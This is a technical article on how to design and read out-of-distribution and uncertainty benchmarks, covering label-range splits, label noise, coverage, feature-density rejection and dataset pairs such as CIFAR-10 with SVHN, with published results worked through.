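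Weighted scores can mislead when extreme cases are scarce. If no test label lies above c, the forecast that puts the least probability there gets the best score, even if that probability is too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that one AI system, WeatherNext 2, had a 21% better weighted score than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records two days ahead. About 99% of the improvement came from cases where no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but a different one from predicting the records that do occur, so a paper should report separately how much each kind of case contributes.

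### Extreme labels with ordinary inputs

The builder of an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set usually hopes that a model's uncertainty will rise on the withheld examples. In our example, about 82% of the withheld examples have x below 2. At any such x, at least half of all examples stay in the training pool, and at x = 1, 84% do. A withheld example at x = 1 therefore has the same input as many training examples and differs only because noise moved its label into the withheld range. Epistemic uncertainty should be low there, but a model that gets this right is given a lower AUROC, as can also happen in a gap split.

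No method that uses only x can flag the withheld examples reliably. The best possible score ranks inputs by x and has an AUROC of 0.88, so judging such a method against a target of 1.0 would underrate it. Catching 95% of the withheld examples with this score means also flagging 43% of the retained ones. Many OOD scores increase with distance from the training data in every direction, which works less well here because inputs far below zero are also unusual but almost never have withheld labels. Using the distance of x from zero as the score gives an AUROC of 0.74.

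Van Velthoven and colleagues make a similar point about weather. A temperature record in one place may arise from conditions that a global model's training data includes from other places, and an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere can occur without breaking any record.

### How much depends on the noise

These problems largely disappear when the input almost determines the label. We repeated the calculations with less noise, moving the cut-off each time so that we still withheld 7.9% of examples.

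| Noise SD | Noise as share of label variance | Oracle's 90% intervals cover | Oracle's average underprediction | Best AUROC from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 81% | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 89.6% | 0.02 | above 0.99 |

The last three columns describe the withheld examples, though AUROC also uses the retained ones. With noise of 0.1, the oracle scores almost as well on the withheld examples as on any others. The ideal learner's error at the cut-off is also small, since it predicts 1.34 for an input whose mean label is 1.42. Much further out, at x = 2, there are almost no training examples to bias a model's prediction, so the prediction depends on how the model extrapolates, which is what the builder wanted to test. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that the exaggerating forecaster no longer won once the predictable part of the outcome was large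 enough.

In this setting, a failure is more informative about the method. *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (2024) uses a toy problem with y = 2x plus noise, where the training inputs and labels both lie below those in the test set. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, correctly predicted higher labels for higher inputs. Kernel ridge regression and XGBoost, a tree ensemble, never predicted a test label above the training maximum.

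When labels have no noise, selecting on the label is just an indirect way of selecting inputs. This is true of the tables built by Cheng and colleagues, where a program computes each label exactly. Most of their withheld rows had every main input within its training range, but this doesn't make the test unfair in the way that x = 1 does in our example, because identical rows can't have different labels. The formula-finding program PySR averaged 76.5% correct on withheld rows with in-range inputs and 69.8% on the others, a difference of only 6.7 percentage points.

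### Checking a split before using it

A builder can estimate the label noise by measuring some items twice. If two technicians count the cells in the same images and their counts differ with a standard deviation of 4, each count has noise of about 4/√2, or 2.8 cells. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 200, that is about 0.2% of the label variance, so selection would do little harm except near the cut-off. Repeated counts miss noise from anything the image does not show, such as cells outside the frame that still count towards the label. A good model's mean squared error includes this noise too, so it gives an approximate upper limit for the total noise variance. This error should be measured on a random split of the full data, because truncation makes the labels look less noisy than they are.

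Next, the builder can check whether the withheld inputs differ from the retained ones by training a classifier to tell them apart without the original labels, then measuring its AUROC on unseen examples. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the inputs barely differ, but it could also mean that the classifier is too weak or had too few examples. In our example, the best possible classifier would reach 0.88, which is also the limit for any OOD score based on x. A high AUROC shows that the groups are separable, though they may still be close together.

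To check whether the withheld inputs are unusually isolated, the builder can measure the distance from each one to its closest training input, then do the same for the in-distribution (ID) test set. If the two sets of distances look alike, the withheld inputs are no more isolated than the ID ones. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a related method, which uses a test point's nearest neighbours to estimate how densely the training data surround it. This estimate correlates with the errors of models that predict atomic energies and forces.

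Distances depend on how we represent the inputs. For images, pixel distances may poorly reflect content, so builders often use a network's internal features instead. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) distinguishes between test sets whose attributes are distributed differently and test sets that lie outside the training data in such a feature space. In one supposedly OOD test, 92% of the materials were inside the region covered by the training data, so the test mostly measured interpolation. Features can also hide differences, because a network trained only on retained labels may discard whatever distinguishes the withheld inputs. Repeating the check with features from another network is therefore worthwhile.

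Finally, the builder can score an oracle in a simulation. This takes a few steps:

1. Fit a reasonable model to all the data and treat its predictions as the true means.
2. Add noise of the estimated size to make new labels.
3. Apply the same cut-off rule.
4. Score the true means and intervals on the withheld examples.

Mantz recommends a similar exercise with mock data, to check whether a fitting method recovers known values. If the oracle's 90% intervals cover 67% of the simulated withheld labels, a method that covers 65% of the real ones may be doing nearly everything right. A method can cover more than the oracle does, say 85%, perhaps by predicting high values everywhere or by making all its intervals very wide, so the builder should also check its errors and interval widths on the ID test set.

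### What the test can show someone who needs extreme values

An obvious reply is that a chemist searching for record-breaking materials doesn't need good predictions of ordinary ones. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) defends a split of this kind because it simulates the search for materials that outperform any in current datasets. The test materials come from familiar structural groups but have formation energies beyond the training range.

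I think this reply is right about the goal but only partly right about the test. A chemist can't choose materials by their true properties, because the search is meant to find those. The chemist has to choose by predictions, and selecting on predictions doesn't cause the same bias. Among the examples for which the oracle predicts more than 2, the average prediction and average label are both 2.37, and the 90% intervals cover 90% of the labels. About 64% of these examples have labels above 2. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast because it avoids this bias. This is another reason to test a search tool on a mixture of extreme and ordinary candidates and check how good its choices are.

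The training set may not match the chemist's situation either. A laboratory's database lacks materials that nobody has made, but if some materials of a given type turned out unusually stiff, they normally stay in the database and a model can learn from them. A label-range split removes those examples. The split is a closer match when the outcome determines what gets recorded, as with the obesity study or the telescope.

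Withholding whole groups of similar inputs avoids some of this distortion. The same materials paper describes a combined split, which moves an entire structural group into the test set if even one member exceeds the energy threshold. The test materials have unfamiliar structures as well as extreme labels. The builder is still selecting on outcomes, since one measurement that is high by chance can exclude a whole group from training, but the groups that stay in training no longer lose individual members for having high labels.

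When label noise is small, a label-range split can support the claim that a method does or doesn't predict beyond the range of its training labels. With noisy labels, the split can still show which of several methods trained on the same retained data comes closest to the extreme values, as long as the paper also reports false alarms and errors on ordinary examples. But it cannot by itself show that a model's intervals are badly calibrated, because even the true intervals would fail this test. A low AUROC is evidence that a model fails to detect unfamiliar inputs only if the builder has shown that the withheld inputs were unfamiliar.

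## What uncertainty methods do on label-range splits

Label noise does little harm in the cell-counting example, because the images are synthetic and a good network can read the count almost exactly. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön tested ten methods on this example in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023). When no label range was withheld, their most accurate method was wrong by 2.2 cells on average, on counts from 1 to 200. So if a method's intervals miss most of the withheld counts, label noise can explain very little of the failure.

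### Training on 50 to 150, testing on 1 to 200

Gustafsson and colleagues drew their images at random from a collection of 200,000, using 10,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. In the baseline task, Cells, all three sets cover the full range of counts. Cells-Tails is the tail split from the earlier examples, with the validation counts restricted too. Cells-Gap uses counts below 50 and above 150 for training. A second task, ChairAngle, is to predict the angle of a computer-rendered chair, between 0 and 90 degrees. Its tail split uses angles from 15 to 75 degrees for training, and its gap split uses angles below 30 and above 60.

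Five of the ten methods give an interval for every image. They are conformal prediction, an ensemble of five ordinary networks, a Gaussian network, an ensemble of five Gaussian networks, and quantile regression, in which the network directly outputs the 5th and 95th percentiles of the target. All use ResNet34, a standard image network. The team trained 20 networks per method and averaged the results over five of them or, for the ensemble methods, over five randomly chosen ensembles.

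Before testing, the team used the validation images to correct every method's intervals. If a method's interval for an image runs from L to U and the true count is y, the image gets the score max(L − y, y − U). For an interval of 100 to 110, a true count of 113 scores 3 because it is 3 cells outside the interval, and a true count of 106 scores −4 because it is 4 cells inside the nearer end. The team then moved both ends of each method's intervals outwards by the 90th percentile of that method's scores, or inwards if the percentile was negative. Every method therefore covers 90% of the validation targets, and coverage far below 90% on the test set must come from the difference between the two sets.

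The table gives each method's coverage on the whole test set, with the implied coverage on the withheld targets in brackets.

| Method | Cells | Cells-Tails | Cells-Gap | ChairAngle-Tails | ChairAngle-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 91% | 55% (21%) | 64% (38%) | 62% (5%) | 66% (18%) |
| Ensemble | 90% | 50% (10%) | 68% (45%) | 61% (4%) | 75% (45%) |
| Gaussian | 90% | 54% (19%) | 66% (42%) | 62% (7%) | 69% (28%) |
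| Gaussian ensemble | 90% | 59% (27%) | 71% (51%) | 62% (5%) | 73% (39%) |
| Quantile regression | 90% | 52% (14%) | 64% (39%) | 66% (18%) | 70% (29%) |

Without a shift, all five methods are almost perfectly calibrated. On Cells-Tails, even the best method covers only 59% of the test targets. That figure overstates its coverage on the withheld counts, because half of the test images have counts from the training range. If the counts are evenly spread and the intervals still cover 90% of that half, then 0.587 = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × c, where c is the coverage on the withheld half, so c = 0.27. Under the same assumptions, a method that missed every withheld count would still cover 45% of the test targets. The other bracketed figures come from the same calculation, with half of the counts or a third of the angles withheld.

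On the tail split of the chair task, the Gaussian ensemble's overall coverage of 62% means that it covered only about 5% of the withheld angles. Its intervals on the validation images averaged 0.77 degrees wide, while the withheld angles lie up to 15 degrees outside the training range. If the network's predictions stopped near the boundary of that range, intervals of that width would cover only the first fraction of a degree beyond it. Gustafsson and colleagues measured interval width only on the validation images, so their results don't show how much the intervals widened on the withheld ones. It would be worth measuring width on both sets of images in any repeat of the test.

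Conformal prediction is a useful comparison because this version gives every image an interval of the same width, so the intervals cannot widen for unfamiliar images. On Cells-Tails it still came within 4 percentage points of the Gaussian ensemble, whose intervals can widen. Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee does not apply under a shift, and Gustafsson and colleagues warn that such guarantees can give users a false sense of security.

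Every method had higher coverage on the gap splits than on the tail splits, as expected, because the gap splits do not require extrapolation. Small differences between methods on Cells-Gap mean little, though, because the standard deviation of coverage across training runs was 11 percentage points for the Gaussian network and 13 for quantile regression.

The team also widened the test range in steps while keeping the training range fixed, and coverage fell steadily. Coverage would fall even if the methods did equally well on all withheld counts, near or far from the training range, because a wider test range contains a larger share of withheld images. The last column of the next table shows the overall coverage of a hypothetical method that covers 90% of familiar counts and 27% of withheld ones, regardless of their distance from the training range.

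| Test range | Share of counts withheld | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 | 0% | 90% |
| 38 to 163 | 21% | 77% |
| 25 to 176 | 34% | 69% |
| 13 to 188 | 43% | 63% |
| 1 to 200 | 50% | 59% |

A steady fall would therefore appear even if distance made no difference. Plotting coverage against the true count, in bins of perhaps ten cells, would help show whether it does.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

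Each of the other five methods combines a Gaussian network or a Gaussian ensemble with an OOD score, and gives no prediction when the score exceeds a threshold. The team set the threshold so that each method would accept 95% of the validation images. Coverage is then computed only on accepted images, so papers also need to report the share of images rejected.

The most successful score uses feature density. After training, the team ran the network on every training image and recorded the 512 features that its last layers use for prediction. They fitted a mixture of four multivariate normal distributions to these features. A test image counts as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under the mixture.

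On Cells-Tails, this method rejected 46% of the test images, and the Gaussian network's coverage rose from 54% to 89%. Half of the test images have counts within the training range. If the method accepted 95% of those, they account for about 48 percentage points of the 54% of test images it accepted. The other 6 points are images with counts outside the training range, so it accepted about 12% of these. Some of them probably have counts just outside the range, where the intervals are still roughly right.

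The network's own predicted variance did much worse as a score. On Cells-Tails, it raised coverage only to 69% while rejecting 31% of the images. On Cells-Gap, it rejected under 3%, a smaller share than on the baseline test set, which contains nothing unfamiliar. The predicted variance was evidently no higher in the gap than elsewhere. This is unsurprising, because a Gaussian network learns its variance from errors on the training data, and nothing in training raises the variance where there are no data.

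Disagreement within the Gaussian ensemble is supposed to solve that problem, but it helped only sometimes. Rejecting the images with the most disagreement raised coverage from 73% to 79% on ChairAngle-Gap. On Cells-Gap it lowered coverage from 71% to 68%, because the intervals contained the true label more often for the rejected images than for the ones kept.

On real data, even feature density helped very little. Six of the benchmark's datasets contain real images, and the table lists four of them in the rows below the four synthetic splits. The last column is calculated from the others, because coverage on all images is the average of coverage on accepted and rejected images, weighted by their shares. Its values are approximate because the published figures are averages over five networks.

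| Dataset | Coverage, all images | Share rejected | Coverage, accepted | Coverage, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 46% | 89% | 14% |
| Cells-Gap | 66% | 51% | 89% | 44% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 34% | 90% | 9% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 35% | 91% | 29% |
| Heart volumes | 73% | 29% | 75% | 68% |
| Skin lesions | 80% | 15% | 82% | 66% |
| Buildings from the air | 70% | 35% | 77% | 57% |
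| Cell nuclei in tissue | 59% | 9% | 60% | 52% |

The heart-volume dataset comes closest to a label-range split. The network estimates the volume of the left ventricle from a single ultrasound frame. The training and validation frames come from the end of a contraction, when the volume is smaller, and the test frames come from just before a contraction, when it is larger. Feature density rejected 29% of the test frames, but coverage was almost as good on the rejected frames (68%) as on the accepted ones (75%), so rejecting them hardly helped. On Cells-Tails, coverage was 14% for rejected inputs and 89% for accepted ones.

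### Why the success did not carry over

Gustafsson and colleagues leave this question open. They suggest that a simple density model of the features may not be good enough for real images. They also tried 2 and 8 mixture components instead of 4, and added a constraint on the network intended to keep its features well spread, but saw no consistent improvement. This makes the explanation somewhat less likely, though a much better density model might still help.

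The design of the test may also explain why rejection restores coverage. Rejection can only do so if the images with bad intervals are also the ones that look unfamiliar, and a synthetic label-range split almost guarantees this. The same program generates every cell image, so the count is the only important difference between the withheld images and the training images. A network trained to count cells has features that respond to the count, so unusual counts are easy to detect, and they are also where the network's predictions go wrong.

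Real images can look unfamiliar for reasons that do not affect the prediction, such as a different camera, and rejecting them discards good predictions. The network can also be wrong about images that look familiar. A small heart when full may have the same volume as a large one after contracting, so the heart test has no clean boundary between familiar and withheld volumes. Heart volume is also harder to predict. The Gaussian ensemble's 90% intervals on familiar hearts averaged 40 units wide, while the paper's two example frames have volumes of about 40 and 86.

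In the other three real datasets in the table, the training and test images come from different places. The skin lesion task trains on Austrian images and tests on Australian ones, the building task moves from two American cities to rural Austria, and the nuclei task moves between hospitals that stain their samples differently. None of these is a label-range split, so they cannot show that feature density would fail on a label-range split of real images. A builder could test this by using only heart frames from the end of a contraction and withholding the largest volumes from training. If feature density works there, the change of phase probably caused the earlier failure. If it fails, the cause is either the use of real images or their noisier labels.

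The nuclei task also shows why methods should not be chosen by their ranking on the synthetic splits. The Gaussian ensemble was best on both cell splits but covered only 55% of the targets here, while conformal prediction covered 84%. The ensemble's intervals were slightly wider than conformal prediction's on the validation images, so it must have made them too narrow on many of the test images, where a fixed width would have done better.

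To compare such different shifts, the team measured the size of each by the rise in average error from validation to test. Larger rises generally went with worse coverage, except on the nuclei. I would not read much into this, because the two quantities are linked by construction. An interval misses its target when the error is large compared with the interval's width.

### Splitting the same data by label and by input

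A method can do badly on a label-range split because the inputs are unfamiliar, because its output cannot leave the training range, or because the builder selected on the outcome. Splitting the same dataset by input as well helps to separate these causes. In the earlier example where y is x plus equally large noise, the oracle's 90% intervals cover only 67% of the labels withheld for exceeding 2. If the builder withholds the same share of examples by input, taking every x above 1.41, the intervals cover 90%. If a method's coverage falls on the input split, selection on the outcome did not cause that drop.

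In *Wasserstein Dropout*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020) used both label and input splits on 14 standard tabular regression datasets, on subjects such as house prices, wine quality and concrete strength. For the label split, they sorted the examples by label, cut them into about ten equal chunks, trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. They called the test extrapolation if the held-out chunk came from either end and interpolation if it came from the middle. The input split works the same way, but sorts the examples by their position along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

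Their own method is a variant of Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons to get many slightly different sub-networks and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. Ordinary training works against this. If the sub-networks' predictions for an input have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their average squared error is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

so training rewards the sub-networks for agreeing even where they are all wrong. Wasserstein dropout minimises this instead:

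(μ − y)² + [σ − √((μ − y)² + σ²)]².

The second term compares the spread of the sub-networks' predictions with their typical error. If the predictions are off by 10 on average and their spread is 2, the term compares 2 with about 10.2 and pushes the predictions further apart.

For all nine methods, prediction errors rose only slightly in the interpolation tests and considerably more in the extrapolation tests, and calibration also worsened under shift. Sicking and colleagues measured calibration by dividing each error by the predicted standard deviation and checking how far the results depart from a standard normal distribution, where 0 is perfect. Wasserstein dropout, the new method, went from 0.50 on ordinary test data to 0.76 on average over the shifted sets. A Gaussian ensemble went from 0.52 to 0.78, and ordinary Monte Carlo dropout from 0.79 to 0.92. Wasserstein dropout was the best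 calibrated of the nine in both conditions, but its lead over the ensemble was small.

The two kinds of split differ most in the worst cases. For three methods, the team divided each test example's error by its predicted standard deviation, then averaged the largest 1% of these ratios. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 2.9. The figures below are means over 110 trained networks per method.

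| Test data | Wasserstein dropout | Gaussian ensemble | Gaussian network with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Input split | 5.9 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Label split | 7.3 | 86.8 | 44.0 |

The input split made all three methods slightly worse, but on the label split the ensemble's worst errors averaged 87 times its stated standard deviation. Selecting on the outcome cannot produce errors that large, since in the earlier example it made the oracle's predictions too low by only 1.32 standard deviations on average. The ensemble must therefore have been badly overconfident on some withheld labels. A few extreme cases account for much of the average, though, since the worst ensemble scored 2,268.

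These failures also account for most of the ensemble's average negative log-likelihood, which rose from 0.3 on ordinary test data to 1,448 on the shifted sets. Negative log-likelihood penalises overconfidence so heavily that a few confident mistakes can outweigh thousands of good predictions. The ensemble's calibration error stayed close to that of Wasserstein dropout, and on the median dataset the two methods performed about equally well. Whether the ensemble is nearly as good as Wasserstein dropout or far worse depends on how much rare failures matter to the user, so a paper should report both the mean and the median.

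Selection on the outcome is still a serious alternative explanation for smaller differences. Sicking and colleagues rescaled the labels to a standard deviation of 1. On the wine, diabetes and song-year datasets, the most accurate method still had an error of about 0.75 to 0.77 on ordinary test data, leaving 56% to 60% of the label variance unexplained. Some of this may be due to the models, but if most of it is noise, even the oracle would fall well short of 90% coverage on the most extreme labels. On the yacht dataset, the best error was 0.04, which leaves less than 0.2% unexplained, so a failure there is much stronger evidence of a problem with the method. Averaging all 14 datasets mixes these two situations, and grouping them by how noisy their labels are would be more informative.

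The input split is also an imperfect control. The first principal component is the direction in which the inputs vary most, and it may have little to do with the target. Withholding one end of it can then be an easy test, so a better result on the input split need not mean that selection caused the failure on the label split. Running the nearest-neighbour check described earlier on both splits can show whether this has happened. Splitting on an input that matters for the target also helps. For the concrete data, the amount of cement is a natural choice, and withholding the middle of its range also gives a gap split.

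The same group used both splits on 13 datasets to test a related method in *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2021). On ordinary test data, a single Gaussian network, an ensemble of five Gaussian networks and the new method tied for the best calibration. The single network did worse only under shift, where the other two had the smallest calibration errors in three of the four tests.

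### Mixed splits in materials science

In materials science, builders often combine splits by label and by structure. The energy-threshold split described earlier does both, because it moves a whole structural group out of training if any member exceeds the threshold. This is realistic for a materials search, but a failure could come from the unfamiliar structures, the extreme energies or both. To help separate the two causes, one further split could withhold whole structural groups regardless of energy, and another could withhold high-energy materials from every group.

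*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MatUQ, a larger benchmark with 1,375 test tasks from six datasets. It compares 12 graph neural networks, which represent a material as a set of linked atoms. MatUQ keeps the two kinds of split separate, with four of its six splitting methods based on the material's structure. The other two, which supply 500 of the tasks, withhold materials with rare property values. In one of these two, each task appears to contain a single test material, which is too little data to measure coverage unless the builder pools the tasks.

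All the networks in MatUQ estimate uncertainty in the same way, by combining dropout with deep evidential regression. In this method, the network outputs a prediction and three further numbers, ν, α and β, for each material. The total uncertainty is

β/(α − 1) + β/(ν(α − 1)),

where the first term stands for noise in the data and the second for the model's lack of knowledge. With α = 3 and β = 4, the first term is 2. If ν = 2, the second is 1, and if ν = 0.5, it is 4. The number ν thus works like an amount of evidence, and the network should output a low ν for unfamiliar materials. Tan and colleagues average the three numbers over 50 runs with different neurons switched off before they compute the total.

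They report that this combined estimate correlated most strongly with the actual errors in most tasks. Like AUROC, a correlation cannot show whether the uncertainties are the right size, and the benchmark's five measures do not include coverage. The result also includes both structural and property-based splits, so someone who cares about extreme property values should look at those 500 tasks separately and add intervals to them.

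Tan and colleagues also report that training for uncertainty made the predictions more accurate. They describe a 70.6% reduction in error as an average over challenging tasks in their abstract, but as the maximum the method achieved on three datasets in their introduction, which is the safer reading.

One of their structural splits groups materials by the arrangement of atoms around each site and withholds one group at a time. For five of the datasets, the team chose the number of groups that made the models' errors largest. This produces a demanding test, which is fine for comparing methods if none of those methods was used to make the choice. But searching for hard cases inflates the errors, much as tuning on the test set shrinks them, so their size is a poor guide to how a model would do on the next new material.

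## How to pair one dataset with another

A classifier's labels have no order, so the builder can't hold out a range of them. The builder can hold out whole classes, but must then train a new network on the remaining classes. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this makes class hold-out awkward for testing existing pre-trained models. Swapping datasets avoids this problem because it leaves the training set unchanged.

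### From two datasets to one AUROC

Suppose we want to know whether a classifier's confidence drops on pictures of things it never learned. We first choose CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) dataset. We train the classifier on most of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, keep the rest for validation, and use the 10,000 test images as the ID test set.

Before choosing an out-of-distribution (OOD) set, we write down the difference it should introduce. If the difference is "photographs of objects outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes", CIFAR-100 is a good candidate because it has similar small photographs in 100 other classes. SVHN also changes the framing and the background. If we write down only "OOD images", we can't tell afterwards which of these changes a high AUROC reflects.

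The OOD set must not share classes with the training set. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made this a rule in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark that runs 35 methods under common conditions. Comparing class names isn't always enough to enforce it. They removed 1,207 images from one OOD set because the images belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

Both sets of images need the size and colour format that the network expects. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are 32 × 32 pixels in colour, and MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images are 28 × 28 in greyscale, so neither pair needs conversion. This has probably helped keep both pairs popular. For other pairs, the paper should describe every conversion, because resizing can leave traces that make OOD images easy to spot.

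The OOD images need the same normalisation as the training images. Networks usually receive z = (p − m)/s, where p is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the training pixels. *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2021) specifies the same m and s for the OOD images in its tests. For MNIST, m is about 0.13 and s about 0.31, so the black background behind each digit becomes about −0.4. Fashion-MNIST has a mean of about 0.29 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. If we normalised it with its own statistics, its black background would become about −0.8, which is below any value in the training data. A method could then detect the clothes because of our preprocessing mistake. When a network is in use, we also can't tell which dataset an image came from, so we have to normalise all images the same way.

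We then run the trained network on both test sets and compute an OOD score for every image, such as the negative maximum softmax probability. The network has to be in evaluation mode because many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which in training mode rescale features using the averages of the current batch. These layers would then rescale a batch containing only SVHN images differently from a batch of CIFAR-10 images.

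Finally, we compute the AUROC from the two lists of scores. If there are several OOD sets, we compute one AUROC for each. We repeat the procedure with several trained networks to see how much the results vary. We should choose all settings using ID validation data, since tuning on the OOD test set inflates results here too.

### How the standard pairs became standard

The practice goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers had often used low-quality or proprietary data, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reused existing public datasets.

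They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on scene photographs from the SUN dataset and on random noise. They tested MNIST classifiers on Omniglot (handwritten characters), notMNIST (characters from typefaces), black-and-white CIFAR-10 images and two kinds of noise. These pairs differ from the ones now in common use; Fashion-MNIST, for example, did not appear until 2017.

Using maximum softmax probability as the confidence, Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against SUN. For MNIST, the AUROC ranged from 85% against notMNIST to 99% against uniform noise. They also pooled all five OOD sets for MNIST and got 91%, but readers can't tell from that figure that the result on notMNIST was weak. The classifier's average confidence on notMNIST was 92%, although notMNIST contains no digits.

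They describe the ID group in one place as the correctly classified test images and in another as all test images. The average precision they list for a random score differs between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although both have 10,000 test images, which suggests they left out the misclassified ones. Misclassified images tend to have low confidence, so leaving them out raises the AUROC. The effect is small for a network that gets 5% of its test images wrong, but it could matter for one that gets 21% wrong, as their CIFAR-100 network did. A new test should include all ID test images, because nobody can remove the errors in advance when the network is in use.

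To find out which datasets researchers were using, Recalcati and colleagues examined 63 articles published from 2015 to 2021.

| Dataset | Share of articles | Articles using it as ID | Articles using it as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 55 | 39 |
| SVHN | 57% | 20 | 34 |
| MNIST | 56% | 32 | 29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19% | 9 | 9 |

These figures count datasets, not pairs, but 87% and 57% add up to 144%, so at least 44% of the articles must have used both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. MNIST with Fashion-MNIST was less common, at most 19%. Recalcati and colleagues attribute the choice of datasets to convenience and the wish to compare results with earlier work.

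Both pairs are still in use. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, a May 2026 preprint, Liu, Gao and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier on Fashion-MNIST and a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN. They compared four versions of evidential deep learning, in which a classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class. On Fashion-MNIST, all four scored between 98.1 and 99.3 out of 100 for the area under the precision-recall curve, using the largest class probability as the confidence. Scores this high leave almost no room to tell methods apart, and Yang and colleagues had already argued in *OpenOOD* that gains such as 99.2% to 99.4% no longer matter much. The SVHN scores ranged more widely, from 78.9 to 89.3. The best method led the next by 4.3 points, but its score had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across runs.

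### Near and far sets

*OpenOOD* defines a near set as one that differs from the training data only in its classes (semantic shift), and a far set as one that also has an obviously different style (covariate shift).

| ID dataset | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | notMNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Textures, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, Places365 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Textures, Places365 |
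| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O | Textures, MNIST, SVHN |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Places365 contains photographs of scenes. Whether a dataset is near or far depends on the dataset it is paired with. For example, Fashion-MNIST is near for MNIST but far for CIFAR-10. SVHN is not among the sets for CIFAR-10, but would be far by the same definition.

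Tiulpin and Blaschko's results only partly support the expectation that near sets are harder to detect. They trained deep ensembles of 11 networks on CIFAR-10, with three network designs, and used the disagreement within each ensemble as the OOD score. The table gives the AUROC for five of their OOD sets.

| OOD set | Group | PreResNet164 | VGG16 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
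| TinyImageNet | Near | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Places365 | Far | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Textures | Far | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SVHN | Far | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

SVHN was the easiest of the five sets for two of the designs and the hardest for VGG16. Results from VGG16 and SVHN alone would therefore be a poor guide to how well deep ensembles detect unfamiliar images in general.

A method that copes with moderately unfamiliar images can still fail on very unfamiliar ones. When Tiulpin and Blaschko trained ensembles of three small networks on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.89 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.41 on textures and 0.09 on noise made of randomly switched pixels. An AUROC of 0.09 means the networks nearly always disagreed more about a real digit than about noise. A test with only near sets would have missed this failure, so at least one far set is worth including, even though far sets are often considered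 too easy.

### Running the pair in both directions

A CIFAR-10 classifier tested on SVHN should have a counterpart trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The reason is that some scores reflect a fixed property of the images and have nothing to do with the training data. Suppose the score s(x) depends only on the image x. If A is the ID set and B the OOD set, the AUROC is

P(s(b) > s(a)) + ½ P(s(b) = s(a)),

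where a and b are random images from A and B. Exchanging the datasets turns the first term into P(s(a) > s(b)), so the two AUROCs must add up to 1. A score of this kind that reaches 0.95 in one direction gets 0.05 in the other.

The deep ensembles pass this check easily. The figures below are for PreResNet164.

| Trained on | Accuracy on ID test set | OOD set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | SVHN | 0.94 |
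| SVHN | 99.5% | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | CIFAR-100 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0% | CIFAR-10 | 0.80 |

The AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN add up to 1.93, so the score must depend on what the networks learned. It could still depend on something superficial, such as whether an image's brightness is typical of the training set, because that can separate the two datasets whichever one the networks were trained on.

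The two directions differ in difficulty. An ensemble trained on SVHN classifies almost every ID image correctly, so its uncertainty on them should be low, which makes the OOD images stand out. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 gets a fifth of its ID images wrong, and many of those probably have high uncertainty too. Some of the difference between 0.90 and 0.80 may therefore reflect how hard the ID task is, so papers should report ID accuracy beside the AUROC.

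### Unequal test sets

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and SVHN has 26,032. This imbalance doesn't affect AUROC, which is the probability that a random image from one set scores higher than a random image from the other. A random score gets 0.50 whatever the sizes. Average precision, the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, changes with the ratio of the two sizes.

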